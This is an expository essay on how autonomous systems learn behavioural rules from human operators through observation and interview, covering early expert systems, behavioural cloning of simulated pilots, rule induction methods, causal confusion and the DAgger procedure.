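# Learning rules for new situations by watching human operators and by questioning them

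## What the system must learn and from which sources

An autonomous system can take over skilled work by learning from its operators, the people who already do that work, such as crane drivers, pilots, nurses and tutors. The system must learn rules for acting that also hold in situations where nobody has observed the operators, because new situations keep arising in a yard or a hospital ward. Engineers get these rules by recording what operators do and by asking them about it. Both methods go back to the early expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement in one narrow field, and both matter again now that companies want language models to do their staff's work.

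### Rules, and why a store of past decisions cannot replace them

A behavioural rule has the form "in situations that meet these conditions, take (or avoid) this action". The conditions concern attributes, which are recorded features of a situation, such as wind speed or whether people are nearby.

PUFF, a program at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, interpreted lung-function tests using 55 if-then rules. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) gives one of them in full. The rule applies when the patient's airway obstruction is at least mild, the diffusion defect (a weakness in passing gas from the lungs to the blood) is at least mild, total lung capacity is at least 110 per cent of the predicted value, and the share of that capacity left in the lungs after breathing out exceeds the prediction by at least 10 points. The program then concludes, with a strength of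 0.9 out of 1, that the disease is emphysema, and adds a finding to the report. Writing a finding is a low-risk action, but a rule for braking or calling a doctor would have the same form.

This rule does not use age, sex or smoking history, although PUFF received all three, so it covers both a 70-year-old smoker and a 40-year-old non-smoker. Leaving out an attribute makes a rule apply to more situations, but it also assumes that the attribute makes no difference. If that assumption is false, the rule will produce wrong actions in the situations where the attribute matters.

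The system needs rules because a store of past decisions, however large, would rarely contain the present situation. Twenty yes/no attributes already allow 1,048,576 combinations, so ten thousand different cases would cover fewer than one in a hundred. If the attributes are measurements instead, an exact match is very unlikely. Feigenbaum's group extracted PUFF's rules with the help of 100 cases and then tried them on 150 others. The rules agreed with an expert's reading in about 90 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the type of disease and on how close a match in severity the group required. The group compared the rules with the expert's opinion, not with what later turned out to be wrong with the patient. A table of the first 100 cases would have given an answer only for a new patient whose readings all equalled an old patient's.

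When no old case matches the new situation, the system can fetch the most similar one, but somebody has to decide which differences count and by how much. For example, driving in the rain at night could be treated as more like driving in the rain by day or more like driving at night in the dry. Deciding how to weigh such differences amounts to writing another rule, one that is harder to read.

### How a situation can be new

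The system learns from traces, which are time-ordered records of situations and the operator's actions in them. A situation is novel if it does not appear in any trace, which can happen in three ways.

A situation may combine familiar attributes in a new way. For example, a learner driver may have had lessons in the rain and lessons after dark, but never driven in the rain after dark.

A situation can also be new because a value lies outside the recorded range. For example, a babysitter who has twice looked after a child with a temperature of 38 °C has no precedent for 40.5 °C.

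A situation may also have a feature that nobody has recorded. For example, a courier firm might log the address, hour and weather of each delivery, but not whether there is a loose dog in the front garden.

The dog is the hardest of these cases to detect. A program can search its traces and find that rain and darkness never occurred together, or that 40.5 is higher than any temperature so far. For the delivery, it finds a perfect match: same address, same hour, dry weather. Nothing in the data marks the morning as unusual, so a system that works only from those columns will walk up to the house as usual. The choice of what to log therefore partly determines what the system can learn.

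### Observation and interview

Observation means learning from traces of the operator's work, without asking the operator anything. The traces show what the operator actually did, including habits the operator has never noticed. Observation can gather many traces because recording runs during the work and takes hardly any of the operator's time. However, the traces don't include the operator's reasons or any situation that did not come up during recording. For those situations, several different rules usually fit the traces equally well.

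An interview is any procedure in which a person or a program questions the operator about the work. Its great advantage is that it can cover situations that have not yet happened. An interviewer can ask about a wet night before there has been one, or how high a temperature has to be before the babysitter rings the parents, and the operator may bring up dogs when the interviewer had not thought of them. Interviews can also bring out reasons, which help in judging how far a rule extends. But they take up the operator's working hours, and the operator's description of the work may differ from the work itself. Feigenbaum observed that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Operators cannot fully put this tacit knowledge into words, though it shows in what they do.

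For maths tutoring, researchers have both experts' replies to pupils and rules that experts stated. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses excerpts from 700 real conversations between maths tutors and children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt contains the last four turns before the tutor's reply and ends with a mistake by the child. Each mistake is paired with the reply a novice tutor gave and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Other researchers had earlier interviewed expert tutors and drawn up a three-step procedure for handling mistakes. So one can ask a language model to infer the experts' rules from their replies, then compare the result with the rules experts stated.

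The expert replies in this collection fall somewhere between watching and questioning. The experts were not working with those children; researchers showed them the conversations and asked what they would have said. But the researchers asked for a reply, not an explanation of how the experts reply, and Cho and colleagues treat the answers as behaviour. That seems reasonable, though a teacher with time to think may write something better than she would have said to the child.

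### The bottleneck, then and now

Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford began work in 1965 on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from instrument readings. Over the next decade the group came to believe that such a program owes its performance mainly to the specialist knowledge in it, and only to a small extent to its general reasoning method. Developers could build the reasoning part once and reuse it. PUFF, for example, ran on the machinery of MYCIN, an earlier program for diagnosing blood infections, with the rules about infections removed. But each new field still required its own knowledge, and by 1977 Feigenbaum was calling the task of acquiring it "the bottleneck problem" in building useful intelligent programs. It later became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because moving what experts know into a program is the slowest step and limits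 how fast the program can be built.

The making of PUFF illustrates why. No medical textbook contained its rules. Engineers and a lung physiologist went through the 100 cases, which the engineers had chosen to span the various states of disease. They wrote down each piece of knowledge as a rule as it emerged, and tested the rules on further cases. The physiologist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated, because the rules had gaps, occasionally contradicted each other, and led by valid logic to wrong diagnoses. Further discussion removed most of these faults.

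All this took less than 50 hours with the expert and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering, which Feigenbaum reports as a pleasant surprise. Twenty person-weeks for 55 rules is still as much as 15 hours of engineering per rule, and the rules covered one kind of test and used reasoning machinery that was already built. At the same pace, a job that needed 5,000 rules would take about 35 person-years. Nobody knows whether the pace would hold, and it could well slow down because every new rule can conflict with the old ones.

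Stanford researchers were already trying to ease the bottleneck in two ways. A program called TEIRESIAS took over part of the interview. When a physician disagreed with a diagnosis, it led him back through the reasoning to the step where he thought it had gone wrong, recorded a corrected or new rule, and reran the case to see whether he was now satisfied. Another program, META-DENDRAL, did not use interviews. It computed rules for how molecules break apart inside the instrument from the recorded spectra of known molecules. In some tests it reproduced rule sets that the group had earlier got from its chemists. It also found new rules, which experts judged excellent, for some families of molecules whose theory the chemists had not fully worked out.

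META-DENDRAL's success carries over only partly to learning from operators. It learned from records of how molecules behaved, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has a theory about them. A nurse's recorded decisions, however, depend on what she noticed, what she was trying to achieve and how tired she was.

Companies began using expert systems seriously in the 1980s, but acquiring the knowledge still took more development time than any other task. *BC Protocol* (2026), which proposes a structured dialogue between two experts to produce training data for language models, argues that these systems failed to scale because engineers lost some of an expert's judgement when they turned it into if-then rules, and because the resulting programs broke down in open-ended settings. It also argues that questioning experts at length has become practical again because language models can train on chains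 of reasoning in the ordinary language experts use. This is a fair point about translation, but it doesn't help with knowledge that experts cannot state in any language. A model trained on an expert's explanations also still has to work out where they stop applying.

The need has come back because general training does not include the particulars of a job. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), which studies agents that play the video game Minecraft, argues that even the largest general models fail in situations that require rare, specialised knowledge. It proposes an agent that learns when and how to question a human expert, treating the expert as one more tool. A game is weak evidence about a workplace, and newer models may know more about Minecraft, but they will not have been trained on what a firm's employees never wrote down.

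Firms have now begun to collect this unwritten material, again through both observation and questioning. Meta chose observation. In April 2026 it was preparing to install software on its US staff's computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen, according to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. According to an internal memo, the purpose was to help the models with things they did badly, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, described a broader aim in which agents would do most of the work, people would direct and review them, and the agents would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Keystrokes can show that someone intervened, but it is much less clear whether they can show why.

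Meta paused the programme in June after it exposed sensitive data to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*). By September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described it as suspended and mentioned worker protests as well as the leak. Observing operators may take little of their time, but a recording of office work captures whatever is on the screen, including any sensitive data.

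Tokyo Gas i-Net, the IT subsidiary of a Japanese gas company, used a language model to interview its experienced project managers because they were retiring and younger staff were leaving too (ITmedia, *ベテランPMが辞めても失いたくない「暗黙知」を“生成AI面談”で残す 東京ガス系が実践したノウハウ継承術*). One program asks the questions, and a second writes a follow-up when an answer hints at something unspoken. The transcripts go into a knowledge base used to review the project plans of less experienced managers. The company based the questions on situations a project manager might face. Hitachi Solutions, which supplies the interviewing program, says that such interviews can end after 15 or 20 minutes, but these lasted 50 to 60. It attributes the difference to the concrete situations in the questions. That is a vendor's explanation, and longer answers don't necessarily produce good rules. The less experienced managers say the system helped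 them see their strengths and weaknesses, but this doesn't show that their projects go better.

### A yard with four recorded cases

A small example shows the difficulty that all these projects face. In a yard, an operator either slows a vehicle or lets it run normally. The log contains four cases, each described by three yes/no attributes: whether there is wind, whether people are near, and whether it is night.

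| Case | Wind | People near | Night | Operator's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | slow |
| 2 | no | no | no | normal |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | slow |
| 4 | no | no | yes | normal |

The system now takes over from the operator. The wind is blowing, and nobody is near. Should it slow the vehicle or let it run normally?

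## How recorded actions are turned into rules

The four cases from the yard are already in the form a learning program needs, with three attributes and one action per case. Recordings of real work, however, are streams of readings and control movements. People have to turn them into cases before a program can do rule induction, which means computing general rules from recorded cases.

Behavioural cloning uses recordings of an operator to learn a controller, called a clone, that maps situations directly to actions. In an early project using this method, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (*Learning to Fly*, 1992) recorded three people flying a simulated aircraft and computed an autopilot from each person's flights.

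### From a flight log to a table of cases

Each person flew the same plan 30 times. The plan had seven stages: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn left to head back, line up with the runway, descend, and land. The simulator added an entry to the log only when the pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or the flaps, so the log did not record when a pilot saw that all was well and left the controls alone. A flight could produce up to 1,000 entries, and the 90 flights produced about 90,000. Each entry held the control settings and 15 readings, such as airspeed, altitude, compass heading and distance from the runway.

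Each action has to be paired with the earlier situation that prompted it. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) estimates that a pilot takes a second or more to react to a sudden event. The simulator therefore kept its recent states in memory and logged each action with the state from some time before. The length of this delay is a guess, because pilots often anticipate events and prepare their responses early. A wrong guess can make the record seriously misleading. In the yard, an operator might slow for someone who has stepped aside by the time the vehicle responds. If the log pairs the slowing with that later moment, she will appear to have slowed when nobody was in the way.

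The researchers divided each flight into seven stages because each stage needed a different manoeuvre. For example, a pilot at 500 feet should be climbing after take-off but descending before landing. The researchers had defined the stages and told the pilots about them, so the learning program did not have to discover them.

They also kept the three pilots' data separate. One pilot may hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle and another by tilting the nose up and down. A program that learned from both would be given different actions for the same situation, with nothing in the data to explain the difference.

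The stick movements needed cleaning too. To bank left, a pilot pushes the stick left for a moment and then lets it return to the centre, and the log recorded every position on the way. These in-between values would have far outnumbered the rest, so a filter kept only the points where the stick was steady or at its furthest. Another program then divided each control's settings into ranges and labelled each range. For example, "pitch up 5" was a large pull on the stick and "pitch up 1" a gentle one. This step loses information because the induction program treated the labels as unrelated names, so it could not take into account that "pitch up 5" is more like "pitch up 4" than like "level pitch".

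The researchers used the raw readings as attributes. These describe the aircraft completely, but not always in the terms a pilot would use. A decision-tree program can test whether a reading is above or below some value, but it can't recognise that a series of positions forms a curve. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes later work by Srinivasan and Camacho, who gave a different learning program a definition of a circle. This required knowing beforehand that circles matter in flying, but it let the program treat a turn as an arc and relate the aircraft's roll angle to the arc's radius by a simple formula (angle = 0.043 × radius − 19.442).

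A missing attribute can also make a rule too general. Kovarik's *Passive Acquisition of CLIPS Rules* describes a program from about 1990 that recorded an expert looking for a leak in a simulated network of vacuum pipes, then replayed the session and asked for reasons. The expert found gauges 1 and 3 abnormal and closed valve 2. A rule naming those specific parts would apply only to that network. So the program replaced the named parts with variables and added a condition about their connection: if a gauge is abnormal and an open valve is connected to it, close the valve.

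The general rule applies to any network, but it matches too many valves because it doesn't require the valve to be in the middle. The expert had chosen valve 2 because it was roughly in the middle, so closing it would show which half contained the leak. The program stored this reason only as a comment next to the rule, so the reason doesn't affect which valve gets closed.

### Two ways to compute a rule

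Once the cases are in a table, a program can look for rules that separate one action from another. Two classic methods are covering algorithms and decision trees. The yard example is small enough to apply both by hand.

Ryszard Michalski's AQ, first described in 1969, is a covering algorithm. To learn when to slow, it treats the "slow" cases as positive and the "normal" cases as negative, and looks for conditions that cover all the positive cases and none of the negative ones. It starts with one positive case, the seed, and considers only conditions that the seed meets (Riddle 1999). If the best condition leaves some positive cases uncovered, AQ picks one of those as the next seed and repeats the search.

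Suppose the seed is case 1, which was windy, with people near, by day. The most general rule is "always slow", but this wrongly covers cases 2 and 4, where the operator let the vehicle run normally. To exclude case 2, AQ needs a condition that holds in case 1 and fails in case 2. "Windy" works, and so does "people near". "By day" does not, because case 2 was also by day. Both "windy" and "people near" exclude case 4 as well, and both cover case 3, the other slow case. AQ therefore needs no second seed, and it has found two rules that fit perfectly:

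- Slow if it is windy.
- Slow if people are near.

Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues note in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* that many rules usually cover every positive case and no negative one. AQ chooses among them by a preference the user sets. A preference for short rules would not help here, since both rules have one condition. A preference for attributes that are cheap to measure might select the rule about wind if a wind gauge costs less than a camera, but that price difference is unrelated to why the operator slowed.

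A decision tree is a series of tests, each on one attribute, that leads to an action. For each test, the program picks the attribute that most reduces the uncertainty about the action, measured as entropy. If a share *p* of the cases are "slow" and the rest are "normal", the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). The yard log has two slow cases and two normal ones, so its entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. A group whose cases all have the same action has an entropy of 0. An attribute's information gain is the entropy before splitting the cases by that attribute minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by their size.

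| Attribute | Actions where "yes" | Actions where "no" | Entropy after the split | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | slow, slow | normal, normal | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| People near | slow, slow | normal, normal | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Night | slow, normal | slow, normal | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The night column doesn't reduce the program's uncertainty about the action, while the wind and "people near" columns each remove it entirely. The program therefore needs to test only one of those two, and they are equally good. It might take whichever column comes first. If wind comes first, the vehicle slows when the wind is blowing and nobody is near. If someone moves the "people near" column to the front, the vehicle runs normally in the same situation.

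More computing can't show whether the operator was responding to the wind or to the people, because the two go together in every case. Both methods do establish that night isn't needed to explain the operator's actions, so a rule based on either wind or people can apply by day and after dark.

### Pruning the rules and flying them

For the flight data, the researchers used C4.5, a decision-tree program by Ross Quinlan. For each pilot it built 28 trees, four for each of the seven stages, to control the elevator (which tilts the nose), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off is short enough to state in full. If the nose is already more than 4 degrees up, the tree keeps the stick level. If it isn't, and the aircraft is moving, the tree pulls the stick back hard. Because of the built-in reaction delay, the nose ended up at about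 11 degrees, close to what the pilot usually reached.

The trees had no explicit links to each other, but they could work together when one changed a reading that another tested. In a simplified version of the left turn, the roller tree banks the aircraft until the wings tilt by more than 8 degrees. Once the tilt exceeds 2 degrees, the elevator tree pulls the nose up, and it pulls harder above 10 degrees. Together, the two trees produce a coordinated turn.

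A tree that fits every entry in a log also fits the pilot's mistakes. Pruning removes branches near the tips of the tree, which often rest on only a few cases. The researchers pruned each tree a little at a time, testing it in the simulator after each cut, until it could no longer control the aircraft. They kept the smallest tree that could still fly it. Matching the pilot's recorded actions was only a means to flying the aircraft properly. A simulator makes this kind of test cheap and safe, but many jobs don't have one.

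The trees ran inside the simulator as ordinary if-statements. The program delayed their outputs by the same time that the researchers had assumed for the pilot, and averaged recent outputs so that the stick moved smoothly. Hand-written code detected each new stage of the flight and switched to the next set of trees. With this help, the autopilots could fly the whole plan, including the landing. They had learned how to use the controls within each stage, but people had supplied the order of the stages and the points at which one ended and another began.

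Pruning has its own risk, which is clearer in the medical tests of AQ15, a later version of AQ. Michalski and colleagues took records of several hundred patients, learned rules from 70 per cent of them and tested the rules on the rest. They did this four times, with a different random selection each time. AQ15 expresses a rule as a list of alternative sets of conditions, any one of which is enough. For each diagnosis, the group tried keeping only the set that covered the most patients. When a patient matched no remaining set, AQ15 chose the closest one.

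For diseases of the lymphatic system, this reduced 12 sets of conditions to 4, and accuracy went from 81 to 82 per cent. For the recurrence of breast cancer, it reduced 41 sets to 2, and accuracy rose to 68 per cent, slightly above the 64 per cent that five specialists achieved. For locating a primary tumour among 22 possible sites, however, it reduced 104 sets to 20, and accuracy fell from 39 to 29 per cent. The data had few patients per site and no strong patterns, so the small sets of conditions were informative.

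A set of conditions that covers only one or two cases may come from an error in the data or describe a rare exception, and the program can't distinguish between the two. This matters a great deal for a system that takes over from an operator, because an emergency stop is likely to be among the rarest actions in the log.

### Clones that do better than their teachers

Pruning also explains why the clones in the flight project flew more smoothly than the pilots they had learned from. Researchers had already seen this clean-up effect in a clone that balanced a pole, and later saw it in clones that operated a simulated crane. Pilots lose concentration, act inconsistently and then have to correct their own mistakes. If these slips vary while the underlying skill stays the same, the skill forms large groups of similar cases and the slips form small ones, which pruning removes.

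The clean-up effect can't remove consistent errors. If a pilot always lands too fast, that habit appears throughout the log, so the clone will land too fast as well.

Sammut also reports that Kerr and Kibira built a clone of a skilled factory scheduler, who moved workers along a telephone assembly line. They logged the scheduler's decisions over 200 shifts in a simulation of the plant, then tested the clone on 25 further shifts with random variations. The clone achieved higher output and a better balanced line than an automatic scheduler built with standard optimisation techniques, and it did at least as well as the human scheduler. The random variations probably helped to make this a fair test, since breakdowns and absences are a normal part of such a job.

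### Learning the goal apart from the controls

The flight clones could beat their teachers only under familiar conditions. Small changes in the starting position or a disturbance during the flight could make them fail entirely. Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, add that the share of cloning attempts that produced a working controller was "typically well below 50%". Clones fail partly because each small error takes them further from anything the pilot did.

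One remedy is to record the operator under worse conditions. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right altitude and heading has nothing more to do, so the log contains few examples of recovering from a deviation. Sammut describes work by Arentz, who added random turbulence to the simulator while the pilots flew. The clones learned from these flights coped better with varied conditions, but this training prepares them only for the kinds of disturbance the simulator produces.

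The other remedy changes what the program learns. The original clones had rules of the form "in this situation, move the stick like this", which did not represent the purpose of the movement. A pilot who is too low knows that she needs to climb, and she can do so by adding thrust or raising the nose. A clone that has only learned to move the stick cannot choose between these two ways of climbing.

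An early example of learning goals separately comes from a plant that made nuclear fuel pellets, where the operators adjusted the controls largely by feel. In work from 1986 that Sammut reviews, Leech first had a program learn which of seven measurements went with a high yield, and only three mattered. The program then learned which settings of the eleven controls produced good values of those three. The combined rules improved the yield considerably. A flight has no single measure like yield to show which moments went well, so the program has to learn the goals from the pilot's traces.

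Bain and Sammut tried this with a system called GRAIL. It learns one set of rules for what the pilot is aiming at and another for what the controls do. For example, the goal rules for take-off set a target of 100 for the angle of the nose (in the units of the log) during most of the climb, and lower targets near 2,000 feet. The effect rules connect the elevator with changes in that angle:

| Elevator setting | Resulting rate of change of the angle |
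|---|---|
| −0.28 | 3 |
| −0.19 | 1 |
| 0.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1 |

Suppose the aircraft is halfway through the climb and the angle is 60. The goal is 100, so the angle must increase by 40. The closest available effect is 3, so GRAIL sets the elevator to −0.28. When the angle reaches 99, the closest effect is 1, and GRAIL eases the elevator to −0.19. At 100 it stops. If a gust pushes the nose down, the same two sets of rules bring it back up, even if the recordings contain no gusts.

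For take-off, GRAIL's rules took 65 lines of code, compared with 221 for the older clone, and they came from one flight instead of 30. Counting flights slightly exaggerates the reduction in data, because GRAIL sampled its flight every 0.2 seconds rather than only when the pilot moved a control. It used 1,014 cases, compared with 1,804 for the older clone. For landing, the rules shrank from 8,542 lines to 680. However, GRAIL approached the runway reasonably well but could not yet match the older clone's landing, and Bain and Sammut had not yet confirmed that it was more robust.

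Suc and Bratko (2000), in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, found that learning the operator's intended path separately from the machine's behaviour usually worked better than direct cloning. Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, built clones that flew in turbulence and applied what they had learned to a route with new manoeuvres.

*Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, by Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, reports the most informative tests. Three pilots flew a circuit in a simulated training aircraft, passing through eight square "windows" in the sky, and landed. From the recordings, one program learned a simple model of how the aircraft responds to the controls, and another learned how the pilots steered. At every moment, the resulting clone calculated where a pilot would want the aircraft to be next and used the model to find the control movement that would bring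 it closest to that position.

The steering rules were simple. The pilot banked more steeply towards the next window the further it lay to one side, and raised or lowered the nose more the further it lay above or below, with an adjustment for the flaps. These rules give only the direction of each relation, so the researchers had to fill in the amounts. They added some common-sense facts, such as that the wings should be level when the window is straight ahead, and generated 50 versions at random. Of these, 27 completed the circuit fully or partially. Partial completion meant landing safely after flying through at least five windows and missing the others by less than 100 feet.

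Šuc and colleagues then tested ten fully successful clones in conditions absent from the recordings. All ten at least partially completed the circuit in turbulence. Eight did so on a changed route, with a sharper left turn than any in the recordings and a climbing right turn, which no pilot had flown. These results show that a clone can handle a manoeuvre it has never been shown, but we can't infer from them how an average clone would do, because the researchers had picked these ten for their success on the original route.

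I think the choice of attributes explains much of this, in addition to the separate learning of goals.

The steering rules describe where the next window is relative to the aircraft, so a turn to a window on the right is a left turn with the sign reversed. The airspeed rule instead used the distance from the runway, and Šuc and colleagues accept that it may not suit other routes. The researchers had to choose the variables for the steering rules themselves, which they name as a limitation.

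### Rules that apply to a degree

Decision trees have sharp boundaries, so a tilt of 8.0 degrees leads to one action and 8.1 to another. Fuzzy control avoids this by letting a condition hold to a degree between 0 and 1. According to Lee's *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (1990), Takagi and Sugeno's method for deriving fuzzy rules from a human operator's control actions dates to 1983. In a Takagi–Sugeno rule, the "if" part is fuzzy and the "then" part is a formula. Suppose one rule for a yard vehicle is "if the wind is light, drive at 20 km/h" and another is "if the wind is strong, drive at 26 minus 0.4 times the wind speed". A wind of 40 km/h might count as light to a degree of 0.25 and strong to a degree of 0.75. The rules give 20 and 10 km/h, and the weighted average is 12.5. To learn from an operator, a program adjusts the numbers in the formulas until the averages are as close as possible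 to the recorded actions. The textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* describes these rules as less intuitive than older fuzzy rules, whose "then" parts are also fuzzy terms. Even so, Zapata, Kawakami and colleagues (1999), in *Extracting fuzzy control rules from experimental human operator data*, used fuzzy rules to model operators, partly to make the operators' mistakes easier to find.

### Rules written by language models

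Language models can now do the induction step for work that consists mainly of language. In the tutoring study by Cho and colleagues, for example, a model infers rules from expert teachers' replies to children's mistakes. C4.5 could use such conversations only after somebody had turned each one into a row of attributes, such as the type of mistake and the number of earlier hints. A language model can read the conversation itself and write a rule in terms that nobody chose in advance. It can also write the rule as a short program, which engineers can run on cases the model has not seen.

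Unlike C4.5, a language model also uses general knowledge when it interprets the cases. Given the four cases from the yard, it might choose "slow if people are near" because its training text contains so many warnings about the danger vehicles pose to pedestrians. That rule may be right, but the operator may instead have slowed because a gust could tip the load, and the four cases fit both explanations equally well. Someone who saw only the finished rule could easily mistake the model's preference for the operator's. Engineers can reduce this risk by asking the model for every simple rule that fits the cases, instead of only the one it ranks highest.

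## Why observation alone leaves new situations undecided

The four cases from the yard do not show what to do when the wind is blowing and nobody is near. Counting the rules that fit all four shows how much else they leave undecided.

### Counting the rival rules

Three yes/no attributes give the yard eight possible situations. A complete rule assigns an action, "slow" or "normal", to each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each recorded case fixes the action in one situation and so halves the number of rules that fit. After four cases, 16 are left. In any situation missing from the log, 8 of these rules slow the vehicle and the other 8 let it run normally.

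A bigger log has the same problem. The earlier example had 20 attributes and ten thousand different cases. For each situation missing from that log, exactly half of the rules that fit the log lead to one action and half to the other.

Most of the 16 rules for the yard are strange, and a preference for simple rules would exclude them. One of them, for example, slows for wind alone by day but not at night. Dropping every rule that uses the time of day leaves four:

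| Rule | Wind, nobody near | People near, no wind |
|---|---|---|
| Slow if it is windy | slow | normal |
| Slow if people are near | normal | slow |
| Slow if it is windy and people are near | normal | normal |
| Slow if it is windy or people are near | slow | slow |

When it is windy and nobody is near, two of these rules slow the vehicle and two don't. An engineer might pick "slow if it is windy or people are near" because it is the most cautious. That makes sense if slowing is always safe, but it would be a poor choice for a vehicle that has to clear a level crossing. Either way, the engineer would be relying on their own view of the risks rather than on anything in the log.

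The same limit applies to office work. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose an agent that starts by only watching a professional. They acknowledge that any finite set of observations fits many different models of how she works. In their design, a person then reviews all of the agent's first drafts, and the agent uses the corrections to guide later ones.

These gaps matter because a system that takes over from an operator will often encounter the missing situations, for several reasons.

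### Attributes that occur together

More recording helps only if it captures times when it is windy with nobody near, or calm with people near. Suppose extra staff come out to tie down loads whenever the wind picks up. A year of traces would contain thousands of cases and still fit both "slow if it is windy" and "slow if people are near".

An attribute can also accompany an action because the action causes it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a program that learns to drive from pictures showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for a while, so the light is on in most of the pictures in which the driver is braking, and the program learns to brake when the light is on, an error known as causal confusion. This fails on the road because the light comes on only after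 the program brakes. A program that can't see the dashboard has to rely on other cues for braking, such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Atari video games. They used two versions of each game, one unchanged and one with a small number on the screen showing the player's previous action. Networks of identical design learned from the same computer-generated demonstrations, and all became almost perfect at predicting the demonstrator's actions in recordings kept back for testing. In Pong, the network trained with the number on screen predicted these actions better than the other, but it scored fewer points when it played.

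The pattern also appears in driving. De Haan and colleagues cite results by Wang and others, who trained programs to drive in the video game GTA V. One program received the current view from above and the car's recent positions, and the other received only the view.

| Measure | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on kept-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
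| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

All three measures of driving got worse while prediction got better, although the collision counts vary too widely to prove much alone. A likely explanation is that drivers mostly continue what they have just been doing, so the recent positions predict the next action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the program learns to repeat the previous action instead of responding to the road.

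Causal confusion is hard to catch with the usual test, in which engineers hold back part of the recordings and check whether the program predicts them correctly. The same operator made those recordings, so the brake light comes on with braking there too, and a program that relies on the light will pass.

The best remedy is to vary the demonstrations so that the attributes don't always occur together. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do this in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* by changing the state in which each demonstration starts. Their method then discards attributes that accompany the expert's actions without influencing them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never discards an attribute that does influence them. They tested it only on two simple control problems, balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm. A yard manager can't control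 the wind, but she could keep people out of the way on a windy afternoon and record what the operator does.

De Haan and colleagues instead trained a single network that could act on any chosen subset of the attributes. With *n* attributes there are 2ⁿ subsets, which makes 8 for the yard. They tried out different subsets in the task itself and used the scores to work out which attributes mattered. On two control problems, tens of trial runs made up most of the lost performance. This needs a reliable score and a place where failed trials do no harm. (They also tried asking the expert about selected situations.)

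One could also record more about the operator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses an eye tracker, assuming that a driver who brakes for a red light will have looked at it. Eye tracking would show whether the yard operator had glanced at the people, but it would be less useful for wind, which is harder to see. Operators also look at things that don't affect what they do.

### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

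A clone can use the right attributes and still fail. In simulations for *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a clone learned to navigate mazes using only attributes that a causal analysis had approved. It got through a medium-sized maze easily. In a large one, it followed the expert's path at first, then gradually drifted off and reached places it couldn't recover from.

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell bounded the expected number of mistakes a clone makes in a run. Let *ε* be the probability that the clone makes a mistake at any one step, averaged over the situations the operator met, and let *T* be the number of steps in the run. The probability of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most *Tε*. After the first mistake, the clone may be in a situation the operator never met, and it could go wrong at every remaining step, which adds up to at most *T* mistakes. Multiplying the two gives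 a bound of *T*²*ε* expected mistakes.

With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, *T*²*ε* is 10 mistakes per run. If one mistake never led to another, the clone would average *Tε* = 0.1 mistakes per run, or one in ten runs. At five decisions a second, 100 steps take 20 seconds. Over a minute, or 300 steps, the two figures become 90 and 0.3.

The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. For the same *ε* and *T*, his formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

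Their remedy is to correct the learner while it operates. The procedure, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a first clone on the operator's traces.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the operator give the action she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add these cases to all the earlier ones, train a new clone on the whole set, and return to step 2.

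After enough rounds, the training set covers the situations that the clone's own mistakes produce. If the clone learns to act well in them, its bound is *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. If she can recover without further cost, *u* is 1 and the bound is 0.1. If the mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a load, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. This bound also uses a different *ε*, the error rate in the situations the clone meets, and 0.001 may be much harder to reach there than on the operator's tidy traces.

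Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and each lap supplied about 1,000 cases. Giving an ordinary clone more of the person's laps didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the clone almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

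By then, the person had supplied about 15,000 steering decisions, most of them for situations the clone had got into. DAgger goes beyond observation because the operator has to answer a question about each of these situations.

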